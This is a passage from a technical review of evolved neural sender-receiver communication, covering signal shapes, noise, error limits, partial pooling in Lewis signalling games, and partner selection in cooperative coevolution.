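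### Four families of waves

To find out how much the finished codes had in common, Lotito and colleagues took the best code from each run with five objects and grouped the codes by similarity. They excluded classification on a limited channel because its codes covered only four objects. The remaining three settings had 20 runs each, giving 60 codes. The clustering algorithm OPTICS, which looks for dense groups of similar items without requiring the number of groups in advance, found four groups.

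| Shape of the waves | Share of codes | Number of codes | Simple sender that produces this shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant from the first step | 53.3% | 32 | One neuron, no self-connection |
| Mostly constant after the second step | 13.3% | 8 | An extra neuron between input and output |
| Exponential-like curve | 23.3% | 14 | One neuron with a positive self-weight |
| Triangular | 10% | 6 | One neuron with a negative self-weight |

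The senders in the last column follow from the equation for a neuron. Lotito and colleagues did not report the wiring of the winning networks. Larger networks could also produce all these shapes.

If the sender is a single linear neuron, the shape of the signal doesn't change how the code works. The pulse in pulse-amplitude modulation (PAM) can be a rising curve or a zigzag as well as a flat wave, because the object still determines only its size. The four families are then four kinds of pulse within one type of code.

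The families are also not sharply separated. The second includes some codes that resemble those in the first, and together the two make up two-thirds of the total. OPTICS left some codes outside any group, and Lotito and colleagues then assigned every code to the family of its nearest neighbour, so the percentages include codes that may not fit their family well.

Lotito and colleagues measured similarity by the *Chebyshev distance*, the largest difference between two signals at any one sample, which depends on the signals' size as well as their shape. A flat wave at 0.5 is only 0.2 away from a zigzag between 0.3 and 0.7, but 4.5 away from a flat wave at 5. Unless they rescaled the signals first, which they do not mention, some of the grouping may reflect how large the signals were. This could help explain why most of the groups consisted of codes from a single setting.

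Lotito and colleagues conclude that the first family is a strong attractor, a form that evolution tends towards from different starting points. The example run that went from triangular to constant waves fits this view. But the simplest sender already emits constant waves, and the regression runs ended so quickly that many of their senders may never have emitted anything else. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the shapes at the end of the runs with those in the first generation.

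### Why the levels stay uneven

On an unlimited channel, linear senders always space their signals evenly, whether or not this helps. On a limited channel the spacing can vary, and Lotito and colleagues found that the best codes did not necessarily have equal gaps. They attribute this to the absence of noise, since equal gaps give no evolutionary advantage without it.

Rounding gives a regression pair plenty of room for uneven levels. Take a receiver with a weight of 5 and no bias, and compare two sets of signal heights:

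| | Object 1 | Object 2 | Object 3 | Object 4 | Object 5 | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even heights | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Receiver's output | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | |
| Uneven heights | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0 |
| Receiver's output | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 4.4 | 4.6 | |

Both codes get the top score of 0 on a noiseless channel, even though the largest gap in the second set is nine times the smallest and a small disturbance could make the receiver confuse objects 2 and 3. Regression imposes some order, since the outputs for objects 2 and 4, for example, must differ by more than 1 to round correctly. A classification receiver can place the boundary between two answers anywhere, so its signals could be closer still. As Gallager notes for PAM, the distance between levels can be infinitesimally small when there is no noise.

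The program also stops at the first pair that makes no mistakes, so the code can't change further. If evolution continued, wide gaps between levels might gain a slight advantage even without noise, because a small mutation would be less likely to push a signal across a boundary and spoil the code for the next generation. With noise on the channel, the advantage is immediate. In the noisy run that Lotito and colleagues plotted, the final levels were almost equally spaced.

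## Ambiguity from a narrow or noisy channel

A regression receiver that multiplies a signal's height by 5 and rounds can distinguish 0.48 from 0.52, as long as both heights arrive unchanged. If a disturbance raises the first to 0.51, the receiver outputs 3 instead of 2. On a perfect channel, a sender and receiver either distinguish two objects or don't, and pooled objects can stay pooled for reasons unrelated to the channel. Noise makes ambiguity a matter of degree, because a receiver can identify an object correctly most of the time and still sometimes confuse it with its neighbour.

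### How far apart signals need to be

Zuidema and de Boer (2006), in *The Evolution of Combinatorial Phonology*, calculate the chance of confusing two signals a distance *d* apart. They assume Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and a listener who picks the nearer signal. The listener errs when the noise carries a signal past the midpoint, which has probability

P(confusion) = 1 − Φ(d / 2σ)

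where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the signals are identical, the listener is wrong half the time. The chance of confusion falls to 31 per cent when *d* equals σ, 16 per cent when it is 2σ, and 2.3 per cent when it is 4σ. Only the ratio of distance to noise matters, so a sender on an unlimited channel can overcome stronger noise by making its signals larger.

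On a limited channel, *N* levels between 0 and 1 can be at most 1/(*N* − 1) apart. Suppose they are evenly spaced and the receiver picks the level nearest to a single sample. The average number of objects it gets right is then

1 + (N − 1) × [2Φ(1 / (2σ(N − 1))) − 1]

With σ at 0.1, this gives:

| Objects | Gap between levels | Success | Objects right on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 2.00 |
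| 3 | 0.5 | 99% | 2.98 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 83% | 4.15 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 48% | 4.79 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 25% | 4.94 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 5% | 4.99 |

No other arrangement of the levels works better with this kind of receiver, because widening one gap helps less than narrowing another by the same amount hurts.

A narrow signal range can also cause errors without noise. A regression receiver's outputs for the first and last of *N* objects must differ by more than *N* − 2 to round correctly. If the signals lie between 0 and 1 and the receiver has no memory, its weight must therefore exceed 3 for five objects and 18 for twenty. With a weight of 18, a mutation that shifts a signal by 0.03 moves the output by more than 0.5, which is enough to make a correct answer wrong.

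In Lotito and colleagues' version of the task with three yes-or-no properties, neither kind of decoding reached a perfect score on a limited channel, whether there were three objects, five or eight. They see this as confirming that a limited amplitude makes the problem harder. But the failure with three objects must have more to do with finding a suitable sender and receiver than with a lack of space, because a range of 0 to 1 has ample room for three signals, and sender-receiver pairs fitted five into it when the objects were numbered.

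### Two experiments with noise

Lotito and colleagues then repeated their basic experiment with Gaussian noise on the signals, setting σ to 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 or 1. In one version, each pair communicated every object once per evaluation, as before. In the other, each pair communicated every object three times, so with five objects a perfect score required 15 correct answers in a row.

They then tested each winning pair on 100 new cases at the same noise level. The table gives the average percentage success over 20 runs, with the spread between runs after the ± sign. A dash means evolution found no error-free pair.

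| Setting | Trials per object | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, unlimited | 1 | 93.00 ± 8.6 | 72.40 ± 19.5 | 52.35 ± 30.2 | 37.15 ± 27.2 |
| | 3 | 95.90 ± 4.6 | 88.60 ± 8.0 | 82.60 ± 9.3 | 94.45 ± 8.9 |
| Regression, limited | 1 | 62.70 ± 8.3 | 36.90 ± 16.1 | 18.45 ± 3.3 | 17.50 ± 3.9 |
| | 3 | 67.45 ± 5.1 | 65.65 ± 14.0 | – | – |
| Classification, unlimited | 1 | 96.55 ± 9.7 | 94.55 ± 7.2 | 88.25 ± 9.3 | 72.75 ± 29.2 |
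| | 3 | 97.00 ± 5.5 | 96.50 ± 4.0 | 93.35 ± 4.6 | 90.95 ± 5.3 |
| Classification, limited (4 objects) | 1 | 47.45 ± 18.2 | 28.25 ± 9.9 | 24.50 ± 6.3 | 26.40 ± 4.6 |
| | 3 | 74.70 ± 7.6 | – | – | – |

Requiring three correct answers per object made a perfect score harder to reach, but wherever evolution reached it, the winners did better in the test. Their test scores were often closer together too. In unlimited regression at σ = 0.5, the spread fell from 30 points to 9. A test of 100 cases has a random error of only about 5 points, so the larger spread reflects real differences between winners. Some pairs had robust codes and others communicated badly, though all had reached a perfect score during evolution.

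On the unlimited channel, the way in which sender and receiver share the work becomes important. Without noise, all one-neuron regression pairs whose weights multiply to 5 are equally good. With noise, a receiver that answers from its last sample multiplies the disturbance by its own weight, so a large sender weight and a small receiver weight work best:

| Sender weight × receiver weight | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
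|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 5 | 68% | 38% | 16% | 8% |
| 5 × 1 | 100% | 99% | 68% | 38% |
| 20 × 0.25 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |

As Lotito and colleagues had expected, classification beat regression on the unlimited channel in every column but one. Classification's use of probabilities cannot explain this, since softmax never changes the receiver's answer. A classification receiver has an advantage at the ends of the range, because output 5 can still be the largest however high the signal for object 5 goes, whereas a regression receiver may overshoot and answer 6. Since only two of the five objects are at the ends, this advantage can add at most 20 percentage points when the gaps between signals are the same for both methods. With one trial per object, classification led by about 36 points at both σ = 0.5 and σ = 1. Its signals must therefore have been further apart relative to the noise,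 or its receivers must have made better use of the ten samples.

These figures don't show how the pairs would cope with other disturbances, because the noise was the same during evolution and testing. *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication* (2025) tests two kinds of disturbance separately. Agents trained with parts of their messages masked did far better than others when messages were incomplete at test time. But that training gave them no advantage when the noise was in the input images and the messages arrived intact.

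### What a limited channel allows

The next table compares the results with what the channel allows, to show how much of the ambiguity comes from crowding. The first row is the best possible code for a receiver that reads one sample, which has five evenly spaced levels at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The second row averages all ten samples, assuming that the noise in each is independent. The third row is the one-neuron limited pair described earlier, with a sender bias of −0.6. Its levels are slightly uneven, and it loses a point whenever it answers with a number outside 1 to 5.

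| Five objects, limited channel | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated: even levels, one sample | 83% | 57% | 36% | 28% |
| Calculated: even levels, average of ten samples | over 99.9% | 96% | 66% | 45% |
| Calculated: one-neuron regression pair, one sample | 67% | 38% | 16% | 8% |
| Measured: regression, one trial per object | 62.7% | 36.9% | 18.45% | 17.5% |
| Measured: regression, three trials per object | 67.45% | 65.65% | – | – |

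With one trial per object, the evolved pairs fell well short of the best single-sample code at every noise level. At the two lower levels, they did about as well as the simple one-neuron pair. The pairs in limited classification fell even further short, reaching 47, 28, 25 and 26 per cent at the four noise levels, while a code with four evenly spaced levels allows 93, 70, 45 and 35 per cent. So the narrow range explains only part of the ambiguity, and the rest comes from poor codes.

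Regression pairs evolved with three trials at σ = 0.2 scored 65.65 per cent on average. A receiver that reads only one sample can expect at most 57 per cent, so at least some of those receivers must have combined several samples.

The gain from averaging samples depends on how the program draws the noise, which the paper doesn't specify. If each sample gets its own disturbance, averaging ten samples divides the noise's standard deviation by √10, or about 3.2. If one disturbance shifts the whole wave, averaging a constant signal doesn't help, but a receiver could cancel the shift in a varying signal by comparing samples within the wave. Lotito and colleagues' published code would show which method the program uses. Either way, the evolved pairs fell far short of the 96 per cent that averaging independent samples would allow at σ = 0.2.

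### When more noise produced a better code

Unlimited regression with three trials broke the general trend. Success fell to 82.6 per cent as the noise grew to σ = 0.5, but rose to 94.45 per cent at σ = 1. If both averages include all 20 runs, the difference is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

Lotito and colleagues suggest that beyond some threshold, noise forces signals further apart, which an unlimited channel makes possible. They take the evenly spaced signals in these runs as confirmation. But a sender made of linear neurons spaces its signals evenly with or without noise, so even spacing is weak evidence. Gaps that grew faster than the noise would be better evidence. Lotito and colleagues also note that the effect did not appear in unlimited classification, where success fell from 93.35 to 90.95 per cent.

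Strong noise makes it harder for a mediocre pair to get the 15 right answers in a row that end a run. In the simple model above, a pair with weights of 5 and 1 is right 68 per cent of the time at σ = 0.5. It succeeds about once in 300 attempts, so in a generation of 400 such pairs one or two would succeed. At σ = 1, the same pair is right 38 per cent of the time and would succeed about once in 1.8 million attempts, so evolution has to continue until larger signals appear.

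That still doesn't explain why success rose. Doubling the sender's weight would exactly offset the doubled noise and restore 68 per cent, so the winners at σ = 1 must have more than offset the noise. One possible cause is feedback, since a linear sender with a large self-weight amplifies its signal at every step. If strong noise makes evolution rely on such amplification, the amplification could easily produce gaps much larger than necessary. Comparing the winners' self-connections at the two noise levels would test this.

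The limited channel provides better evidence that noise improves spacing, because sigmoid senders can produce uneven levels, yet the levels in the plotted run at σ = 0.1 are nearly even. This is only a single run, however.

An earlier experiment using a different method found a more drastic change. Shibata (2017), in *Communications that Emerge through Reinforcement Learning Using a (Recurrent) Neural Network*, describes the 2005 experiment, which placed two recurrent networks on a ring. The sender could see where the receiver was but could not move. It sent two continuous signals, one after the other, and the receiver then had to reach the sender in one step. Both networks learned from reward alone.

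When the networks learned without noise, the sender's signals varied irregularly with the receiver's position. The receiver could still reach its goal in one step, but it did poorly once noise was present. When the networks learned with noise from the start, each signal became almost binary, although nothing in the set-up required discrete signals. Together, the two signals indicated which of four areas the receiver was in. Shibata doubts that noise alone can explain why language is discrete, but the experiment shows that noise can make the signals on a continuous channel nearly discrete.

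### Agreement by luck

A noisy channel can also make a pair look better than it is, because the error-free pair that ends a run may have been lucky. Lotito and colleagues don't estimate how often this happens, but a rough calculation suggests it matters a great deal.

A pair that gets each object right half the time has a 1/32 chance of passing a test with one trial for each of five objects. If all 400 pairs in a generation were like this, about 12 would pass. With three trials per object, the chance falls to 1/32,768, and about one pair would pass every 80 generations.

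A real population contains pairs of different quality. Suppose that 390 pairs are right half the time and ten are right 90 per cent of the time. The average number of pairs that pass in one generation is:

| | One trial per object | Three trials per object |
|---|---|---|
| From the 390 mediocre pairs | 12.2 | 0.01 |
| From the 10 good pairs | 5.9 | 2.1 |

With one trial, two-thirds of the pairs that pass are mediocre, but with three trials almost all of them are good. This is probably the main reason three trials gave higher and more consistent test results.

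The 400 pairs are not independent, because every network belongs to 20 of them and a good sender improves all its pairs at once. This doesn't affect the averages in the table, but it makes successes come in clusters, so we can't use the averages to calculate the exact chance that at least one pair passes in a given generation.

Luck distorts selection even before a run ends, because each sender keeps only its score with its best partner. A sender that is right half the time with every receiver makes 2.5 mistakes on average with each, but it has a 98 per cent chance of making at most one mistake with at least one of its 20 partners. Best-partner scoring is harmless when scores are exact, but when they are noisy it favours networks that were lucky in testing.

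With enough noise, a pair can pass by guessing. A receiver that picks one of four answers at random gets all four objects right once in 256 attempts. No blind guesser can do better, since favouring one answer makes the others less likely. Among 400 guessing pairs, one or two would pass per generation on average. With five objects the chance is one in 3,125, and a pair would pass about every eight generations.

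This seems to be what happened in the tests. Limited classification with one trial per object scored 28.25, 24.50 and 26.40 per cent at the three higher noise levels, where a blind guess among four objects would score 25 per cent. Limited regression scored 18.45 and 17.50 per cent at the two highest, compared with 20 per cent for a guess among five. These pairs had all reached a perfect score during evolution, yet on average they communicated almost nothing. The regression pairs may have scored slightly below chance because a noisy output can fall outside the range from 1 to 5 and so match no object.

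Three trials per object nearly rule out success by guessing. With four objects, a guesser passes about once in 17 million attempts, and a full run tests only four million pairs. With three trials, limited classification produced no error-free pair at σ = 0.2 or above. In several places, the dashes in the results table mark settings where the stricter test stopped lucky pairs from counting as solutions, so they don't necessarily mean worse communication than the numbers above them.

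### The error limit

In these experiments the researchers decide how many objects a pair must communicate. If that number could evolve, noise would limit the size of a useful vocabulary. *An error limit for the evolution of language* (Nowak, Krakauer and Dress, 1999) showed that when listeners can mistake signals for one another, adding signals beyond a certain point no longer raises the fitness of a simple language.

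Plotkin and Nowak (2000), in *Language Evolution and Information Theory*, give a compact formula for this. They assign each pair of signals *i* and *k* a similarity *s*ᵢₖ, which is 1 when a signal is compared with itself and falls with distance. The chance of recognising signal *i* is 1 divided by the sum of its similarities to all the signals, itself included. If speaker and listener share a code with one signal per object, the payoff *F* is the average number of objects they communicate correctly:

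F = Σᵢ (1 / Σₖ sᵢₖ)

A new signal adds a term to the outer sum, but it also makes every existing signal a little harder to recognise. *Major Transitions in Language Evolution* (2001) gives an example in which signals are points between 0 and 1 and similarity falls exponentially with distance, *s*ᵢₖ = e^(−αdᵢₖ). The payoff can then never exceed 1 + α/2, however many signals there are and wherever they lie. If α is 4, for example, the limit is 3. Evenly spaced signals give:

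| Signals | Objects communicated on average |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 2.52 |
| 5 | 2.81 |
| 9 | 2.85 |

Going from two signals to three adds more than half an object, while going from five to nine adds almost nothing. The receiver that picks the nearest level on a limited channel has a similar limit of about 1 + 0.4/σ objects. At σ = 0.1, the limit is five, which the last column of the first table approaches. At σ = 1, it is only 1.4, compared with an average of 1 for blind guessing.

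Extra signals can even lower the payoff if some objects matter more than others. Suppose two objects are worth 1 each and have signals at 0 and 1. With α at 4, the payoff is 1.96. A third object worth 0.1, with a signal halfway between them, adds 0.08 but reduces the payoff from the first two to 1.73, so the total falls to 1.81. The new signal raises the total only if its object is worth more than about 0.29. Nowak and colleagues conclude that the best simple language uses a few signals for a few valuable objects. Lotito and colleagues' pairs can't leave objects out, since they need every one for a perfect score.

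Combining signals into longer sequences overcomes the limit. Plotkin and Nowak relate this to Claude Shannon's noisy coding theorem, which applies to any channel that transmits some information. If the information per symbol stays below the channel's capacity, there are codes whose number of words grows exponentially with word length while the chance of error falls exponentially. A language can therefore name many objects reliably by building words from a few distinct sounds, which it could not do with a separate sound for each object.

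Zuidema and de Boer object that longer words also take more time. A speaker could also reduce the effect of noise by holding a single sound for that extra time, so a fair comparison needs signals of equal duration. For example, to identify one of Shibata's four areas over a channel between 0 and 1, with independent noise of σ = 0.2, a sender could pick one of four levels and send it twice. A receiver that averaged the two samples would be right 82 per cent of the time. If the sender instead used two binary signals, as Shibata's did, the receiver would be right 99 per cent of the time.

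Zuidema and de Boer made this kind of comparison by computer. They represented nine signals as paths of ten points through a two-dimensional space of sounds, changed the paths at random, and kept any change that made the signals easier to tell apart. The estimated rate of correct recognition reached 98 per cent, compared with 97 per cent for nine stationary signals. Unlike the stationary signals, the paths could come close together at some moments as long as they were far apart at others, so their end points alone would have given only 72 per cent.

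The ten samples in the five-object task allow a much better code than constant levels. There are ten ways to choose two objects out of five, so each sample can represent a different pair. In each sample, the sender emits 1 for the objects in that pair and 0 for the others. Any two objects then have different values in six of the ten samples. With independent noise of σ = 0.5, a receiver that picked the wave most similar to the signal it received would be right at least 97 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for five constant levels averaged over the same ten samples.

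Evolution did not find a more robust code like this one. Limited regression with three trials produced no error-free pair at that noise level. To use such a code, the sender would have had to evolve a different ten-step pattern for each object, and the receiver would have had to treat each step differently, although a recurrent network uses the same weights at every step. A network that starts with a single neuron can produce a constant level immediately, but it would need internal timing to use the more robust code.

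## Why a partly shared code can be stable

Even on a perfect channel, a population can keep using one signal for two objects, although every sender and receiver would gain from having a separate signal for each object. Huttegger and colleagues studied how this happens in Lewis's signalling game. In their model, large populations of senders and receivers meet at random, and offspring inherit their parent's strategy.

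Their basic model is the *replicator dynamics*. If xᵢ is the share of senders that use strategy *i*, then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (Wᵢ − W̄)

where Wᵢ is the strategy's average payoff against the current receivers and W̄ is the average payoff of all the senders. The same equation applies to the receivers. Strategies that score above average become more common, and the others become rarer. In the version that proceeds generation by generation, each share grows by the factor Wᵢ/W̄, so a strategy with a share of 10 per cent and a payoff of 0.6 rises to 12 per cent if the average is 0.5. A strategy with a share of zero stays at zero.

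Since senders and receivers always get the same payoff, the average payoff never falls under these dynamics. The populations therefore approach a resting point, but it may not be the best one.

### Two equally likely objects

With two equally likely objects, there are two perfect codes, and strategies that ignore the object or the signal are right half the time. Let y₁ and y₂ be the shares of receivers that follow code 1 and code 2. The senders' average payoffs are:

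| Sender | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Uses code 1 | ½ + (y₁ − y₂)/2 |
| Uses code 2 | ½ − (y₁ − y₂)/2 |
| Always sends the same signal | ½ |

If slightly more receivers use code 1 than code 2, senders with code 1 score best and spread. This gives receivers with code 1 an advantage, and the imbalance grows until everyone uses code 1. If one code is more common among senders and the other among receivers, one side eventually switches, unless the two tendencies balance exactly.

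Pooling, in which every sender always sends the same signal and every receiver ignores it, can't last either. If a few senders and receivers with code 1 arrive, they score ½ with the existing population, as its members do with each other, but 1 among themselves, so they spread. Huttegger and colleagues showed that almost every starting point leads to a signalling system, and all their simulations with two objects ended in such a system.

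### Three objects and a mixed population

With three objects, each side has 27 strategies. About 4.7 per cent of random starting points led to partial pooling instead. In a typical case, all the senders use signal 1 for both object 1 and object 2. For object 3, some use signal 2 and others use signal 3. All the receivers choose object 3 in response to signal 2 or signal 3, but in response to signal 1, some choose object 1 and others choose object 2. Every pair gets object 3 and one of the other two objects right, so the payoff is always ⅔, whatever the proportions of these strategies.

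In the table below, Senders A and B and Receivers A and B are native to such a population. Sender C and Receiver C share a perfect code.

| | Receiver A: signal 1 → answer 1, signals 2 and 3 → answer 3 | Receiver B: signal 1 → answer 2, signals 2 and 3 → answer 3 | Receiver C: each signal → answer of the same number |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sender A:** objects 1 and 2 → signal 1, object 3 → signal 2 | ⅔ | ⅔ | ⅓ |
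| **Sender B:** objects 1 and 2 → signal 1, object 3 → signal 3 | ⅔ | ⅔ | ⅔ |
| **Sender C:** each object → signal of the same number | ⅔ | ⅓ | 1 |

Suppose the natives on each side are half A and half B. Sender C differs from Sender B only in using signal 2 instead of signal 1 for object 2. Half the receivers get object 2 right with Sender B, because they answer 2 to signal 1. All the receivers take signal 2 to mean object 3, so Sender C loses half an object and averages ½ instead of ⅔. Receiver C answers 2 to signal 2, so it gets object 3 wrong with the half of the senders that use signal 2 for object 3. It also averages ½.

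Sender C and Receiver C would score 1 together, but they seldom meet while both are rare. In this evenly mixed population, Sender C does better than the average native sender only if more than a quarter of the receivers are Receiver C. Likewise, Receiver C does better than the average native receiver only if more than a quarter of the senders are Sender C. Selection removes both newcomers long before they reach that share.

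The mixture keeps the ambiguity stable. If all the natives were Sender B and Receiver A, no sender would use signal 2 and no receiver would ever answer 2. Sender C and Receiver C would do as well with the natives as the natives do with each other, and better among themselves, so they would spread. Skyrms's earlier example of partial pooling also leaves a signal unused. Neither the sender nor the receiver can improve that code alone, but a few senders and receivers with the right code can invade it.

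Huttegger and colleagues analysed only the strategies most closely involved. *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning* (Huttegger, 2007) and *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal signaling system* (Pawlowitsch, 2008) proved by different methods that partial pooling can also trap populations in the full game whenever there are more than two equally likely objects.

### Which ambiguities can last

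This result resolved an apparent contradiction. In 1999, Martin Nowak and David Krakauer simulated agents that started with random signals and found that the population sometimes settled on one signal for two objects while another signal went unused. They suggested that such a code could be evolutionarily stable. But Karl Wärneryd had proved in 1993 that only signalling systems are evolutionarily stable in the strict sense.

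Pawlowitsch (2006), in *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal proto-language*, explains that some ambiguous codes have a weaker property, *neutral stability*. A small group of newcomers can do as well as the natives of such a population, but no better. In this game, neutral stability means that a population that starts close enough to the code stays close to it. Wärneryd had also considered neutral stability, but only for populations in which everyone on the same side uses the same strategy. In a mixed population, what matters is how often senders use each signal for each object and how often receivers give each answer. On average, a random pair communicates

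F = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ qⱼᵢ

objects, where pᵢⱼ is the share of senders that use signal *j* for object *i*, and qⱼᵢ is the share of receivers that answer *i* to signal *j*. For the three-object population above, F is 2.

Pawlowitsch found that an equilibrium can be neutrally stable even if two objects share a signal or two signals share an object. Two patterns rule this out:

- Two signals are both linked to the same two objects, as when half the population uses signals 1 and 2 one way round and the other half uses them the other way round.
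- A signal is unused while there is an object that no receiver ever gives as an answer.

In the first pattern, a slight majority for one way of matching signals to objects can grow. In the second, newcomers can use the spare signal for the missing object without doing worse. With two equally likely objects and two signals, every equilibrium except a signalling system has one of these patterns, so ambiguity never lasts in that case. The mixed three-object population has neither pattern. Its senders use all three signals, and its receivers give all three answers.

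### Population size and mutation

The replicator dynamics describe populations so large that chance has no effect. Huttegger and colleagues used the *Moran process* to study smaller ones. At each step, one sender strategy and one receiver strategy reproduce, with a probability that depends on how common they are and how well they score. A randomly chosen member of each population then adopts the strategy that reproduced there. Without mutation, this continues until each population has only one strategy left.

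With mutation, an individual occasionally adopts a random strategy, so the populations never settle completely. For those runs, Huttegger and colleagues waited 100 generations per population member and counted a run as reaching a signalling system if the average payoff was above 0.85. The table gives the share of three-object runs that ended in a signalling system.

| Size of each population | No mutation | 1% mutation | 5% mutation |
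|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 93.4% | 94.2% | 98.0% |
| 1,000 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 97.8% |
| 100 | 41.4% | 62.9% | 79.5% |

Small populations do badly because they can lose good strategies by chance. When 100 senders start with 27 strategies, each strategy has fewer than four users on average. If the last user of a code disappears from one population, those who use the same code in the other population lose their advantage. Even with two objects, where the replicator dynamics almost always produce a signalling system, populations of 1,000 reached a signalling system in just over 98 per cent of runs.

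Mutation restores lost strategies, but mutants also make mistakes. The average payoff in successful runs was about 0.98 with 1 per cent mutation and about 0.905 with 5 per cent.

Mutation can also free a large population from partial pooling. In simulations of the replicator dynamics with mutation rates of 0.1 and 1 per cent, the three-object game always ended near a signalling system. The payoffs suggest that this happens because mutation keeps supplying Receiver C, which does better with Sender B than with Sender A and so helps Sender B to spread. As Sender B spreads, signal 2 falls out of use, and Receiver C loses less by giving it a new meaning. Other perfect codes push the population in other directions, but a small imbalance is enough to tip the population toward one of them.

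A population can stay near partial pooling for a long time, even when partial pooling is not strictly stable, because small departures from it grow slowly. In a reduced game with six strategies on each side and 1 per cent mutation, they grow at a rate of about 0.003. Without mutation, selection removes newcomers from an evenly mixed population at a rate of ⅙, more than 50 times as fast.

### When one object is more common

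If one of two objects is more common than the other, even total pooling can be stable. Suppose object 1 occurs 80 per cent of the time. If half the senders always send signal 1, the other half always send signal 2, and every receiver always answers object 1, everyone scores 0.8.

A new receiver that follows either code is right 80 per cent of the time with half the senders and 20 per cent of the time with the other half, so it averages only 0.5. *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games* explains that this is enough for a newcomer to establish itself when the objects are equally likely, because the natives also score 0.5, but here the natives score higher. New senders that distinguish the objects do no worse than the natives, but they gain nothing without receivers that respond to them. The more unequal the objects' probabilities are, the more often evolution ends in pooling.

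Unequal event frequencies have a similar effect on agents that learn. In *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, they made pooling more likely under several learning rules. Pooling became rarer or disappeared with some kinds of mutation and with rules under which agents also learned from failure. *Evolutionary stability conditions for signaling games with costly signals* considers games in which events differ in frequency and signals differ in cost. In these games, some starting points still lead to codes that communicate less than they could.

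### Doing passably with everyone

A guesser can get a higher average score even when the senders use perfect codes. Suppose again that object 1 occurs 80 per cent of the time, but now half the senders use code 1 and half use code 2.

| Receiver | With code 1 senders | With code 2 senders | Average | Best partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows code 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Follows code 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
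| Always answers 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If the program averages scores over partners, selection favours the guesser, although it can never be part of a perfect pair. A receiver with code 1 has a higher average than the guesser only if over 80 per cent of the senders use code 1. Once guessers have taken over, all senders score 0.8, so selection no longer favours a sender that distinguishes the objects. If the program uses only the score with the best partner, receivers that follow either code outscore the guesser from the start.

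This is an example of *relative overgeneralisation*, in which cooperative coevolution tends to favour individuals that do passably with many partners over those that do perfectly with the right one. *Cooperative Coevolution and Univariate Estimation of Distribution Algorithms* calls the winners "jacks-of-all-trades" and credits Paul Wiegand with identifying the problem. Wiegand's *An Analysis of Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms* (2003) used a model much like the replicator dynamics and concluded that these algorithms are not generally suited to finding the single best solution to a fixed problem. A broad range of fairly good combinations can attract both populations even if a better one exists, because partners from that range are easier to find.

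Lotito and colleagues' five objects count equally, so a guesser has no such advantage in their task. But an average score across senders would do little to separate receivers at the start. Suppose 20 senders each assign one of five fixed signals to each object at random. Every receiver then gets one object right on average, whether it always gives the same answer or gives a different answer to each signal. With the best of the 20 senders, a receiver that always gives the same answer still gets exactly one object right, but one that gives a different answer to each signal gets about 2.8 right on average. Best-partner scoring therefore favours receivers that distinguish signals before any code exists.

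### Evidence on choosing partners

Later results on cooperative coevolution were more encouraging than Wiegand's. *Theoretical Convergence Guarantees for Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms* (2010) proves that these algorithms can converge to the best solution with suitable settings and enough resources. One proof by Liviu Panait rates each candidate by its best score over all possible partners. It assumes a single best solution, but a signalling game has several equally good codes.

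Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013), in *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning*, tested how many partners an individual needs. In their clearest example, two populations of 32 each evolved a number, and the reward, which depended on both numbers, had a broad peak of 950 and a narrow peak of 1,050. Each individual tried a fixed number of partners and kept its best score. Every run was limited to 17,600 tests, and the table gives averages over 250 runs.

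| Partners per individual | Average final reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 960 |
| 2 | 989 |
| 5 | 1,031 |
| 10 | 1,042 |
| 10 for five generations, then 2 | 1,047 |

Runs with ten partners had time for only a tenth as many generations as runs with one, but they found the higher peak more reliably. Starting with ten partners and then switching to two worked better still. Once a population has gathered around a solution, its members are so similar that extra partners add little information. On the other four test functions, the number of partners made only a small difference, and on two of them ten partners did slightly worse on average than one.

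Panait, Sullivan and Luke also tested agents that learned from rewards instead of evolving. One of their games closely resembles the choice between two codes. Each agent chooses *a*, *b* or *c*. The pair gets 10 if both choose *a* or both choose *c*, but loses 10 if one chooses *a* and the other *c*. They get 2 if both choose *b*, and nothing otherwise. Against a partner that chooses at random, *a* and *c* average 0 while *b* averages ⅔, so judging choices by their average reward favours *b*, the safe option.

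The agents were *lenient*, so they ignored most low rewards at first but counted more of them as they gained experience with an action. In every run, they agreed on one of the two best solutions, *a* in about half the runs and *c* in the rest. Becoming stricter also helps keep a lucky reward from misleading agents, which is also a risk with best-partner scoring on a noisy channel. In a game with random rewards, where an inferior choice could give the highest single reward, lenient agents found the best solution in 93.5 per cent of runs.

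*Theoretical Advantages of Lenient Learners* (Panait, Tuyls and Luke, 2008) concludes that the degree of lenience matters much more than whether agents evolve or learn from rewards. This conclusion is based on mathematical models of both processes in two coordination problems.

The benefit also depends on how closely the two parts interact. Nadizar and Medvet (2023), in *On the Effects of Collaborators Selection and Aggregation in Cooperative Coevolution*, compared scoring an individual by its best, median or worst result across its partners. In one problem, one population evolved formulas and the other evolved the numbers to put into them. Using the best result worked best, followed by the median and then the worst. In a second problem, one population evolved a neural network's weights and the other evolved which connections to keep. The best and median did about equally well, but using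 the worst failed unless there were few partners. In general, a few partners were enough. The populations in the second problem evolved parts of the same network, so the result may not carry over to a sender and a receiver.

### What best-partner scoring costs

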